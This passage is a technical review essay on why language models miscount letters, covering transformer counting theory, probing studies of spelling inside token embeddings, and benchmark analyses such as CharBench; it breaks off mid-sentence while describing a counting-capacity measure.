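Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers combine information from different tokens through a step called attention. Attention gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average, which doesn't preserve totals. For example, a's make up two-thirds of the letters in both "aab" and "aabaab", though the second has twice as many. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer with no information about position couldn't tell the two apart. Real models receive information about position, so they can count in principle.

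Yehudai and colleagues analyse two ways to count. One gives each kind of token its own slot in the hidden state. With an alphabet of three letters, a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1). The average over "aabac" is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and multiplying by the length, 5, gives three a's, one b and one c. A single layer can do this perfectly if a hidden state has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. With a larger vocabulary, tokens have to share slots and their counts get mixed together. Once the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the hidden state, the error on some inputs must grow with the square root of the text's length.

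The other way to count is to attend only to the tokens that match. If a letter occurs c times, each match gets a weight of 1/c, and a later step has to turn that fraction back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. The part of the network that makes the conversion has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, so any model of fixed size fails once the text is long enough.

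They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the method. For a sequence in which one token repeats N times, the error on some input is at least

N/2 − A / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where m is the size of the vocabulary, d is the length of a hidden state, and A is a constant that depends on the size of the model's weights and its number of layers. The limit tightens as the vocabulary grows and loosens as hidden states get longer. For realistic sizes it is very loose. With 100,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,000 numbers, the second term is about 350 times A. Even if A were only 1, the formula would rule out nothing until a token had repeated about 700 times, and in a deep network A is likely to be much larger. It places no limit on counting the letters in a word.

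Small transformers that Yehudai and colleagues trained from scratch got worse at counting as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. Larger hidden states and more layers delayed this but didn't prevent it. Four existing models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, answering directly, made larger errors on longer sequences. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training leaned heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The researchers attribute the remaining rise in errors to a limit of the architecture, but the gap between models that share the architecture is at least as striking and suggests that training matters too.

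Xu and Ma tested a version of this theory on words, reasoning that those with more distinct letters should be harder. They found no such link in GPT-4o and Llama 3, only a clear drop in accuracy once words reached ten letters. That doesn't refute the theorems, because a modern hidden state has thousands of numbers, enough to represent each of the 26 English letters separately.

### When one more item makes no difference

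*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes another obstacle to counting. A model computes its next token from the hidden state of the last token in the text, so that one hidden state has to reflect the whole count. Attention averages over the tokens, so in a row of 1s, going from 50 to 51 changes the average less than going from 5 to 6. As the rows get longer, the final hidden states of two rows that differ by a single 1 therefore get closer together. Once the difference falls below the computer's numerical precision, the two hidden states are identical and the model must give both rows the same answer. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance.

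Barbero and colleagues compared such pairs in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, to see how soon this happens. For rows of identical digits, the difference was close to the limit of precision at a length of around 50. Varying the digits delayed the effect. In a related copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart.

They also asked Gemini 1.5, then Google's leading model, to count ones in a row, add up 1 + 1 + … + 1, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100. The researchers suspect that it was estimating the quantity at a glance, as people do with two or three objects, and giving a familiar number. Zhang and colleagues explain why a model might do that. Counting one item at a time takes a step per item, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to take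 those steps. Writing out the steps avoids this limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes.

These results concern idealised networks or older models. Much of the analysis by Yehudai and colleagues covers a single layer, their results for deeper networks assume bounded weights, and they leave models with over 100 billion parameters to future work. Gemini 1.5 is several generations behind Google's current models. The results also don't match the scale of "strawberry", since hidden states that merge after 50 identical digits can't explain a miscount of three r's. Zhang and colleagues themselves think a model as large as GPT-4 has enough layers to count to ten. The theory makes it plausible that transformers count poorly in general. For short words, the counting view also requires that models never learned to count reliably when answering immediately,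 even for counts within their capacity.

### What the counting view predicts

If counting causes the failures, models should have little trouble with questions that require no counting, however the tokeniser splits the text. The open models' substring scores are already evidence against this.

If counting causes the failures, errors should increase with the size of the count. A word with three r's should be harder than a word with one, however the tokeniser splits it, and long strings should be harder than short ones. *CharBench* reports that word length and the true count matter more than tokenisation in counting questions, although long tokens do make it harder to locate a letter. The relationship may not be smooth, because models also tend to answer with common numbers. *Embers of autoregression* reports that accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10 when models were asked how many words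 were in a list. In every model but Llama 3, accuracy was more closely related to how common the number is in text than to how large it is.

If counting causes the errors, they should also persist when every letter is its own token, and in material with no spelling to recover, such as lists of words or rows of identical symbols. Each model should have some length beyond which it can no longer count exactly, a limit Dai and Fan call its counting capacity. The best evidence against the first prediction is Shin and Kaneko's finding that GPT-4 counted words almost perfectly but letters badly. If counting were the only problem, GPT-4 should have done about equally badly on both, unless the word questions involved smaller counts.

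## Whether models represent the letters inside a token

A model's wrong answers can't show whether it lacked information about the letters or failed to use it. Several groups of researchers have therefore examined the numbers that models compute while producing an answer.

### Reading a hidden state

The usual tool is a linear readout, which research papers call a "probe". A researcher runs a model on many words, saves the hidden state of one token at one layer, and trains a small separate classifier to predict some fact about the word from it, such as how many r's it contains. The language model itself doesn't change. If h is the hidden state and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, the readout computes

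z = W h

and picks the answer with the highest score in z. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (2, −1), and training had produced the weights (−1, 0) for "no r's", (0.5, 1) for "one" and (1, −1) for "two". The scores would be −2, 0 and 3, so the readout would answer "two". Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Some researchers replace the linear readout with a small neural network, which can find information that a linear one misses.

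A classifier with that many weights can memorise its training words, so researchers test it on words that were not in its training set. They often also train a second copy on random numbers or shuffled answers, to measure how well it does when the inputs are unrelated to the answers.

A good score shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The readout may also be relying on something that correlates with the letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, point out that about 12% of American English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. A readout that could recognise adverbs would therefore be good at predicting which words contain a y, even if the hidden state did not encode spelling.

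A readout can also compute something that the model never computes. If a hidden state encodes that "straw" has one r and "berry" has two, the readout can learn to add these counts, whether or not the model does. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Spelling in the embeddings

The first place to look for a token's spelling is its embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for the token before any layer processes it. Both the spelling and the embedding are the same in every sentence.

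In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell a token using only the token's embedding. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. Because seeing "dog" in training might make "dogs" easier to spell, they repeated the experiment after removing the 20 training tokens most similar to each test token, and again after also removing words with the same dictionary form. The table shows the share of test tokens that the network spelled perfectly.

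| Model | All training tokens | Similar tokens removed | Related words also removed | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8% | 18.2% | 17.7% | 0% |
| GPT2-Medium | 32.9% | 17.9% | 16.5% | 0% |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 0% |

Embeddings hold some spelling information, since the same network trained on random numbers instead of embeddings spelled nothing correctly. But almost half of the score depended on the network having seen similar tokens in training, so readout studies that leave those tokens in the training data may overstate how much spelling the embeddings hold.

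They also trained the embeddings of a new RoBERTa-Large to encode spelling before training the model on any text, and a fresh readout could then spell 93.5% of unseen tokens. After 1,000 of roughly 16,000 training steps, the model was no better at predicting missing words than one that had started from random embeddings. This fits Cosma and colleagues' argument that ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn spelling.

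Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. Their best model, GPT-J, scored 93.7 on average, where guessing gives about 50. This average seems too high given their results for single letters, which were over 93 for the easiest (j, w, x, q and z) but only 83 to 86 for u, a, o and e. Sato and Sasano concluded that the reported average scores were for the letter z alone, and got 88.0% for GPT-J over the whole alphabet.

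Even that result was partly inflated by word length. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one, and embeddings reflect length, so a readout can do fairly well by guessing "yes" for long tokens. When Sato and Sasano matched the length distributions of tokens with and without each letter, GPT-J fell to 84.0% and GPT-2 to 75.5%. The letters a token contains can therefore be read fairly reliably from GPT-J's embeddings. That isn't enough to count them, because knowing that "berry" contains an r doesn't tell you whether it has one or two.

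### How the letters get in

Small models pick up spelling from indirect clues. One is merge order, as Sato and Sasano's random-letter experiment showed. They also isolated the clues that come from English spelling. They cut words into chunks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent | erp | ris | e, and trained a small model on the result. A readout predicted whether a chunk contained a given letter with 80.3% accuracy for chunks inside a word, but with 50.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, for chunks at the start of a word.

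The difference comes from the neighbouring chunks. English limits which letters can follow "ent", so a model that learns which chunks follow each other also learns something about their letters. A chunk at the start of a word follows a space, which puts no such limit on it. Common words that the tokeniser keeps whole also have no neighbouring chunks within the word, which may be part of why Google's T5 spelled them worst.

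A model trained on whole words must rely on weaker clues to their letters. Some come from meaning, since words that begin with sl often involve sliding (slip, slide, slope). Others come from grammar, since plurals tend to end in s and past tenses in ed. When Sato and Sasano trained a model on whole words, the readout scored 61.2%. It fell to 58.2% when they stripped endings such as -s and -ed from the training text, and to 57.3% when they also stripped endings such as -ly and -tion.

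Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models may also learn letters because the same word reaches them in many forms. GPT-J's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into d | ictionary, while the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d | icion | ary. They estimate that a long word like this appears in over 200 different splits in a large body of text. Learning the letters would let a model treat all these splits as one word. To test this, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some words re-split at random. Re-splitting 5% of words raised the readout's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but re-splitting half lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely to learn well.

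All these clues are statistical, so they make it likely that a token contains a given letter but don't provide a list of its letters in order. They also can't fully explain how large models spell, because those models spell far better than the clues alone would allow. Sato and Sasano note that web text may include word lists and spelling rules that teach letters directly, and that they don't know which clues larger models use.

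### Writing the letters one at a time

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, noted that models can spell out a word but often can't name the letter at a given position in it. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three examples of spelled-out words, then asked them to spell single tokens with at least five letters. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% perfectly. Accuracy was nearly the same for 5-letter and 14-letter tokens, which suggests that long tokens aren't harder to spell.

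They then trained small neural networks to identify each of the first five letters of a token from its embedding, because linear readouts couldn't recover the letters at all. In three of the models, these networks identified the first letter over 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. Amber's embeddings contained little information even about the first letter.

Kaushal and Mahowald could detect the second letter of a token almost as well as the first, which seems to conflict with this finding, but they tested only whether a letter occurs somewhere in the token. An embedding may reflect that "token" contains a k but not that the k comes third. Knowing which letters are present is little help in answering a question such as "what is the seventh letter?"

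The models still spelled the later letters correctly, so they must get those letters after the embedding. To find out where, Hiraoka and Inui trained readouts on the hidden states at every layer as the models spelled. For instance, when a model had written "t o" and was about to write "k", they tried to read the k from the hidden state of the "o". In most of the models, accuracy was fair in the early layers, dipped in the middle and then jumped at the "breakthrough" layer. In Llama 3, this layer was a little under halfway through the network.

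High accuracy in the last layers was inevitable, because the model is about to write the letter and its hidden state has to reflect that. The layer where accuracy jumped is more informative. In three of the four models, it was the layer where attention to the original token was strongest, which suggests that the model retrieves each letter from the token as needed.

If so, spelling out a word and counting its letters directly are different tasks. A model that spells out the word can return to it for every letter, while one that answers directly must find every r and add them up in a single pass through its layers. Hiraoka and Inui didn't test counting, but they similarly conclude that models learn spelling as a routine that doesn't necessarily carry over to spelling backwards or inserting a letter.

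### Building words out of letters

Models also do the opposite of spelling and combine pieces into words. When the tokeniser splits a word, the model must put the pieces back together before it can treat them as one word, which researchers call detokenisation. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process with activation patching, which tests whether a part of a model matters by copying that part's output from one run into another.

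Researchers took words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token and split them into pieces. The model rebuilt some of these words well, such as "poor" from po | or, so that the hidden state of the last piece closely resembled that of the whole word. It failed to rebuild others, such as "error" from err | or. Since the second piece is the same in both words, the difference must come from information about the first piece. The researchers ran the model on po | or, saved the output of one component, and inserted it at the same place while the model was processing err | or. If the component carries the missing information, the hidden state of "or" should now resemble that of "poor".

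Researchers usually express the effect as the share of the gap that the copy closes:

share closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

The resemblance to the source word (1 would be a perfect match) was about 0.95 in the successful runs and 0.43 in the failed ones. Copying the output of the second layer's attention step from the successful runs into the failed ones closed 53% of that gap, raising the resemblance to about 0.71. The same copy between ordinary two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6%.

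Busigin and Pinter then reversed the design with pairs that share their first piece, such as fo | lder and fo | od. Copying the attention output now had almost no effect, but copying the output of the layer's feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern early in the network in all 12 models they examined.

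The same thing happens when a model receives nothing but single letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models ordinary test questions split into one letter per token. At each layer, they compared every letter's hidden state with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and counted a token from the original text as recovered if it was among the five best matches for any letter. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with recovery measured at the best layer.

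| Model | Accuracy, normal text | Accuracy, single letters | Original tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

After showing that the words could be recovered, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that pointed towards the recovered word. Removing it from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while starting in later layers made little difference. Preventing letters of the same word from attending to one another in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. These results show that the models use the recovered words. But Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama and lost far less accuracy, so the number of recovered words alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses. Yang and colleagues think that recovery in the early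 layers matters most.

This complicates a popular test of the tokenisation view, which is to separate the letters and see whether the errors disappear. A model given s, t, r, a, w and so on may rebuild "strawberry" within a few layers and then work with the whole word. That might help explain why Xu and Ma's models did no better with single-letter tokens. But the questions in this study were about meaning, so rebuilding the words suited the task. The study doesn't show that the models lose the letters in the process, or that they would rebuild the words if asked to count letters.

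In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained linear readouts on Qwen 2.5 7B to predict how often each character occurs in a string of several tokens, using only the hidden state of the last token. The readouts' scores rose sharply within the first two or three layers, as information from the earlier tokens reached the last one. Scores were highest for ordinary words and strings of special symbols, lower for misspelled words and lowest for random letters. Readouts trained on shuffled answers did far worse on all four kinds of string.

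Random strings came last even though tokenisers tend to break them into short tokens, whose letters readouts recover best. The main difficulty may therefore be gathering letters from several tokens into one place. A familiar word gives the model something to gather them into. The comparison is rough, because the four kinds of string use different sets of characters and may differ in length.

### A count that doesn't reach the answer

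Datta and colleagues argue that models often compute the right count but that their last layers then suppress it.

The models scored close to chance on 10,000 prompts, and Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1". Each prompt was an unfinished sentence such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the researchers took the most likely next token as the answer.

Next, they trained a linear readout for each letter and layer to predict the count. They drew 1,000 words for each possible count from the dictionary site Wiktionary, including 1,000 words without the letter, and kept the training and test words separate. In Qwen 2.5 3B, they compared three places in the prompt:

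| Where the readout looks | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count within that token | Over 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% |

Some of the information seems to get lost before it reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Still, the readouts did far better than the model's own answers, and they could recover the correct count even when the model gave a wrong one.

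To see what happens to the count, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a hidden state from the middle of the network to show which token the model would write if there were no more layers. They tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's eventual answer and the correct one, which widened in the last layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer's attention step accounted for about 9 percentage points, its feed-forward step for about 8, and the previous layer's feed-forward step for another 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final feed-forward step accounted for about 7.5 points, nearly all of the effect.

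Finally, they used activation patching on pairs of prompts such as these:

- "The number of a's in apple is", with the answer 1
- "The number of p's in apple is", with the answer 2

The researchers copied parts of the first run into the second and measured how far the model moved towards answering 1. The effects were weak and scattered, mostly under 5% for any one layer's attention. If a few components carried the count to the end of the prompt, copying them should have had a large effect, as copying a single component did for Busigin and Pinter. One attention head (a unit of the attention step) in Qwen's last layer pushed the answer the wrong way by 10 to 15%, which fits with suppression.

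### How much of the claim holds up

The readouts are good evidence that these models hold information about letters, but weaker evidence that they compute the count. A linear readout at the end of a word can add up separate facts about its tokens, as with "straw" and "berry", even if the model never does. Datta and colleagues didn't train a control readout on random answers, arguing that they didn't need one because no word appeared in both training and testing. That rules out memorising whole words, but related words such as "apple" and "apples" could still be split between the two sets, and removing similar tokens nearly halved the scores in Itzhak and Levy's study.

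A more serious problem with the suppression result is that the researchers measured the gap only on the roughly 100 questions the model got wrong. On those questions, the wrong answer always ends up more likely than the right one, so the gap has to open somewhere. In early layers, the method may give hardly any probability to any digit, and the gap would then be small simply because the model hasn't started to choose an answer. For a model that always answers "1", a widening gap may mean only that the last layers are settling on "1". To show suppression, the researchers would need to find that the correct answer was more likely than the wrong one at some layer and then became less likely.

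The patching results don't fill that gap. The researchers used only pairs in which the model already favoured the correct answer to the first prompt. For a model that nearly always answers "1", the correct answer to most of those first prompts is probably 1, so the experiment may have traced the model's tendency to answer "1" rather than a counting process. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't give a complete causal account.

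Datta and colleagues also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The larger ones failed in the same way as the smaller ones, and so did versions trained to follow instructions, which scored around 40%. They infer that the problem is structural and that making models larger won't fix it. But going from 3 to 9 billion parameters is a small step, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, gave the right number of distinct letters for most of Xu and Ma's words, which it couldn't have done by always giving the same number. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o's replies could include written working, whereas Datta and colleagues allowed only one token.

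The gap between the readouts and the answers does hold up. A simple classifier can usually recover the number of r's from a small model's hidden state, while the model writes "1" for almost every word. Missing letter information alone would not easily explain this. The gap suggests that small models contain much of the information needed but haven't learned to turn it into an answer in a single pass. A decisive experiment would do what Yang and colleagues did with words: find the part of the hidden state that carries the count, change it from two to three, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

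## Whether the way a word is split predicts the errors

If tokenisation causes the failures, a model's errors should depend on where the tokeniser cuts a word. To see how, it helps to work out what a model that receives tokens must do to write, say, the seventh letter of a word.

### Finding the seventh letter

GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into str | aw | berry. To find the seventh letter, a model has to know the length of each token, add up the lengths until the total reaches or passes seven, and know the order of the letters in the token where that happens.

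| Token | Letters in it | Running total | Positions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| str | 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| aw | 2 | 5 | 4 and 5 |
| berry | 5 | 10 | 6 to 10 |

The seventh letter of "strawberry" falls in the token "berry". Five letters come before that token, so the answer is its second letter (7 − 5 = 2), which is e. Finding the position of a given letter uses the same quantities. The last r in "strawberry" is the fourth letter of "berry", so its position is 5 + 4 = 9.

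A model can make a mistake when adding up token lengths or when finding the letter inside a token. A model with the wrong length for "aw" would land one letter off, while one with the right total but unsure of the letter order in "berry" might answer r. Splitting a word into more tokens means more adding but fewer letters to keep in order within each token. GPT-4o's tokeniser keeps "strawberry" whole after a space, so the model has nothing to add up but must know the seventh letter of a ten-letter token. If adding is the weak step, errors should rise with the number of tokens. If letter order is the weak step, they should rise with the length of the token that holds the letter.

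Models can add up token lengths, at least roughly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The researchers found that the model tracks how many characters are already on the current line by accumulating the lengths of the tokens. When they replaced the part of the hidden state that carried the count with the values for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line, so it does use the total. But a readout of the count was typically off by about five characters on lines of up to 150. That is accurate enough to decide whether the next word fits, but not to pick out the seventh letter. The error is probably smaller for short counts, which the model represents more sharply than long ones.

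Models seem to work out a word's length only when the task requires it. Acharya and colleagues trained linear readouts on 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Readouts from a word's own tokens predicted its length no better than a rule based only on which letters the word contained. When the prompt asked for the length and gave three examples, a readout taken just before the model answered beat that rule by 38 percentage points.

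Models have more trouble placing a letter the further it is into a token. When Hiraoka and Inui had models spell out single tokens, every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, but accuracy declined from there, and the reported lower bound was only 70% by the fifth letter. Those models wrote the letters in order, whereas a model asked directly for the seventh letter has to find it without writing out the earlier ones.

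### What CharBench measured

*CharBench*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, is the largest test of how the split relates to the errors. Its researchers took 175,000 strings from a public sample of training text, spread evenly over lengths of 4 to 10 characters, and generated four kinds of question from them:

- how often a given character occurs (4 for the s's in "mississippi")
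- how many different characters there are (5 in "balloon")
- where a given character first occurs (2 for the e in "cheese", counting from 0)
- where a given character last occurs (7 for the n in "cinnamon", counting from 0)

They tested seven models with public byte-pair encoding tokenisers. The models were instructed to reply with only the final number, so they answered without writing out any steps.

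| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter count | 77.3% | 89.5% | 61.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | 30.6% (Mistral 7B) |
| First position | 43.6% | 64.7% | 20.8% (Mistral 7B) |
| Last position | 32.4% | 63.1% | 15.9% (Mistral 7B) |

The "strawberry" question is by far the easiest of the four, and questions about position are the hardest. This counts against treating letter counting as the typical failure.

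The questions about a letter's first and last positions have the same answer when the letter occurs only once, as most letters in a short string do. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.9% on the first position and 38.7% on the last, so the wording of the question must explain some of the gap. On the "last" question, models tended to give positions that were too late, as if the word "last" had biased them towards the end of the string. GPT-4o's two scores differ by only 1.5 points.

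### What the correlations mean

The researchers then scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and correlated the scores with properties of the string. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means accuracy falls as the property rises. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the best of the seven models.

| Question | Length of string | True answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
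|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter count | −0.099 | −0.340 | 0.009 | |
| Different letters | −0.301 | −0.099 | −0.108 | |
| First position | −0.136 | −0.170 | 0.059 | −0.245 |
| Last position | −0.180 | −0.126 | 0.020 | −0.259 |

In letter counting, the number of tokens in a word has almost no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy, but accuracy falls as the true count rises. In the "nth letter" questions, the number of tokens again hardly matters, and the best predictor of an error is the length of the token that contains the letter.

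Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relation accounts for. For token length and the first position, that is 0.245² = 0.06, or 6% of the variation in whether GPT-4o gets the answer right.

Six per cent understates the effect. Each answer is either right or wrong, so much of the variation would remain unexplained even if token length fixed the exact chance of success. It is more useful to measure how far accuracy drops when token length increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. That drop equals the correlation times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. For the first position this is 0.245 × √(0.647 × 0.353) = 0.117, or about 12 percentage points. The same calculation for letter counting gives about 10 points for the true count and 0.3 points for the number of tokens.

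These results favour the tokenisation view for questions about position and the counting view for questions about counts. They also fit Sato and Sasano's finding that readouts recover letters better from short tokens. Acharya and colleagues found a similar division between counting and position. On their letter-counting questions, readouts beat the models' own answers by 10 to 15 points at every model size, so the models left some of the information unused. The gap was close to zero on questions about which letter stands at a given position. A small model that gets the nth letter wrong probably doesn't encode that letter in any form a linear readout can find.

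The result for token length is strongest in GPT-4o and weaker in the other models. Across seven models and two position questions, token length is the best predictor in only four of 14 cases. For Mistral 7B, the correlations are close to zero (−0.048 and −0.019). Mistral was right so rarely that it may have been guessing throughout, in which case it had no knowledge of letter positions for longer tokens to obscure.

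*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* suggests that guessing may also explain part of the link it found between errors and the true count. If a model always answers "1", as some small models nearly do, its accuracy falls steeply as the count rises. Mistral looks like such a model. It beat Llama 3.3 70B on letter counting by 10 points despite being a tenth of the size, and it shows the strongest link, at −0.531. The seven models also tended to undercount.

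Models seem to have a similar habit when asked how many different letters a string contains. For three of the models, accuracy correlated at over 0.64 with the share of letters in the string that are different. A model that always answered with the string's length would be right exactly when no letter repeats, which would produce a similar pattern. It is hard to tell from correlations how much of each score comes from such fallback answers.

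### Holding the length of the word fixed

Long tokens occur mostly in long words, and long words are harder anyway. CharBench correlates one property at a time, so the effect of token length could in principle be an effect of word length in disguise. A partial correlation deals with this by removing the influence of a third quantity. If x is the property, y is whether the answer was right and z is the length of the string, then

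r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

CharBench reports two of the three correlations on the right, but not r_xz, the correlation between token length and string length. For GPT-4o and the first position, the numerator is −0.245 + 0.136 × r_xz. Since r_xz can't exceed 1, the numerator can't exceed −0.109. The numerator for the last position is also negative, whatever the value of r_xz. String length therefore can't fully account for the effect of token length.

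Longer strings have more tokens and are also harder, so token count should correlate negatively with accuracy, yet for GPT-4o's position questions the correlation is slightly positive. Some benefit from having more tokens must be offsetting the harm from length. The size of that benefit depends on how closely token count follows letter count. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.466 between the two, for 2,007 English words and the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. If that figure roughly holds for GPT-4o's tokeniser, the partial correlations between token count and accuracy, controlling for length, are 0.14 for the first position, 0.12 for the last and 0.06 for letter counting. Among strings of equal length, GPT-4o therefore answers position questions slightly better when the string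 is split into more tokens, which is the opposite of what one would expect if adding up token lengths were the weak step.

Tuck and Verma held word length fixed in their test and found no effect of the split. They gave models 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which the player lists words made only from seven given letters, one of which must appear in every word. Models found 27.5% of the four-letter answers and 8.7% of the seven-letter ones. Among the Qwen3 models, which share a tokeniser, the partial correlation between success and the number of tokens was −0.004 with word length held fixed. The partial correlation between success and word length was −0.399 with the number of tokens held fixed.

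In a puzzle like this, however, the model has to think of a word before its spelling matters, and long words are rarer. At each length from four to seven letters, models found single-token words slightly more often than two-token words, probably because tokenisers keep common words whole. That advantage would make it hard to detect any harm from hiding the letters inside a single token. Tuck and Verma's result is good evidence against using token count as a general measure of difficulty, but weak evidence about whether the way a word is split affects finding a letter inside it.

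### Whether models miss the same questions

If the strings themselves caused the errors, different models should fail on the same ones. CharBench measures this for each pair of models by dividing the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. If two models each miss 100 questions and 50 of those are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. The overlap was negligible for letter counting. For last-position questions it was substantial for most pairs, but GPT-4o had little overlap with any other model.

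The overlap depends partly on how often models are wrong, so a higher overlap for position errors than for counting errors doesn't by itself show that only the position errors have a shared cause. Two models that each miss a share e of the questions at random will have an overlap of e / (2 − e). That is 13% at the average error rate for letter counting (23%) and 51% at the average rate for the last position (68%). GPT-4o would also overlap less than the others because it makes fewer mistakes.

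GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use the same tokeniser, so they receive every string split in the same places. They still fail on largely different strings. The split can make a question harder, but what a model learned about its tokens in training must also matter.

### English strings, older models

CharBench is observational. It looks for patterns in strings as the tokeniser happened to cut them, because putting dashes or spaces between letters, as Xu and Ma and others did, makes the text unlike anything in training. As a result, token length is confounded with everything else that distinguishes long tokens. A ten-letter token, for example, is usually a common word, and models may have trouble with common words for reasons unrelated to token length. Only an experiment that changes how the same word is split could separate the effect of token length from that of word frequency.

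The position questions also ask only where a given letter stands, whereas "write the seventh letter" gives a position and asks for the letter. The arithmetic is the same, but a model could be better at one than the other. All the strings are English. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

Newer open models do better on at least one of the steps. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on questions that include counting the characters in a string. With four examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The remaining errors were often off by one. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, answered 11 for "undeclared", which has ten letters and is split into the tokens unde | cl | ared.

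Larni and colleagues argue that the way a word is split into tokens causes these errors. Without written reasoning or examples, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. That fall doesn't show much by itself, because words of six tokens are nearly always long and they didn't control for length. They also found that accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but the random strings were usually shorter. Tokenisers cut random strings into pieces of about 1.9 letters and English words into pieces of about 3.2, so three tokens hold about six random letters but nine or ten letters of English.

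Their better comparison pairs each English word with a random string of the same length. They made 197 such comparisons across all tasks and settings, and 25 showed a significant difference. Random strings were easier in 23 of the 25. If familiarity were what mattered, the English words should have been easier, so this suggests that shorter tokens help. The advantage is modest, since the other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

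They also asked for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so a model had to keep an exact count over several hundred tokens. The best model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right with four examples and its reasoning switched on, and none of the others got above 0.5%. Miscounting by one character makes the answer wrong, even if the model knows the spelling of every token. Counting many items is difficult in itself, including when each item is a whole token and there is no spelling to recover.

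## Counting and indexing when every item is a separate token

To help separate the two explanations, researchers give a model a list in which every item is its own token and ask it to count the items or find one by its position. No letters are hidden, so a model that fails letter tasks only because of its tokeniser should succeed here. Any remaining errors must come from counting or tracking positions.

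### How far models can count identical items

Dai and Fan tested 205 models on the simplest version of this task, counting how many times "a" occurs in a row of a's separated by commas. They told each model to reply with only a number and counted only exact answers as correct. They started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length, until the model had clearly lost count. They tested many models twice, with reasoning on and off, for a total of 296 measurements.

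One way to summarise such a record is by the length at which the model makes its first mistake. But in 284 of the 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some greater length, so the first mistake is usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan instead look for the length that best divides the record into a part where the model is mostly right and a part where it is mostly wrong. For each possible cut k in a record of n answers, they compute

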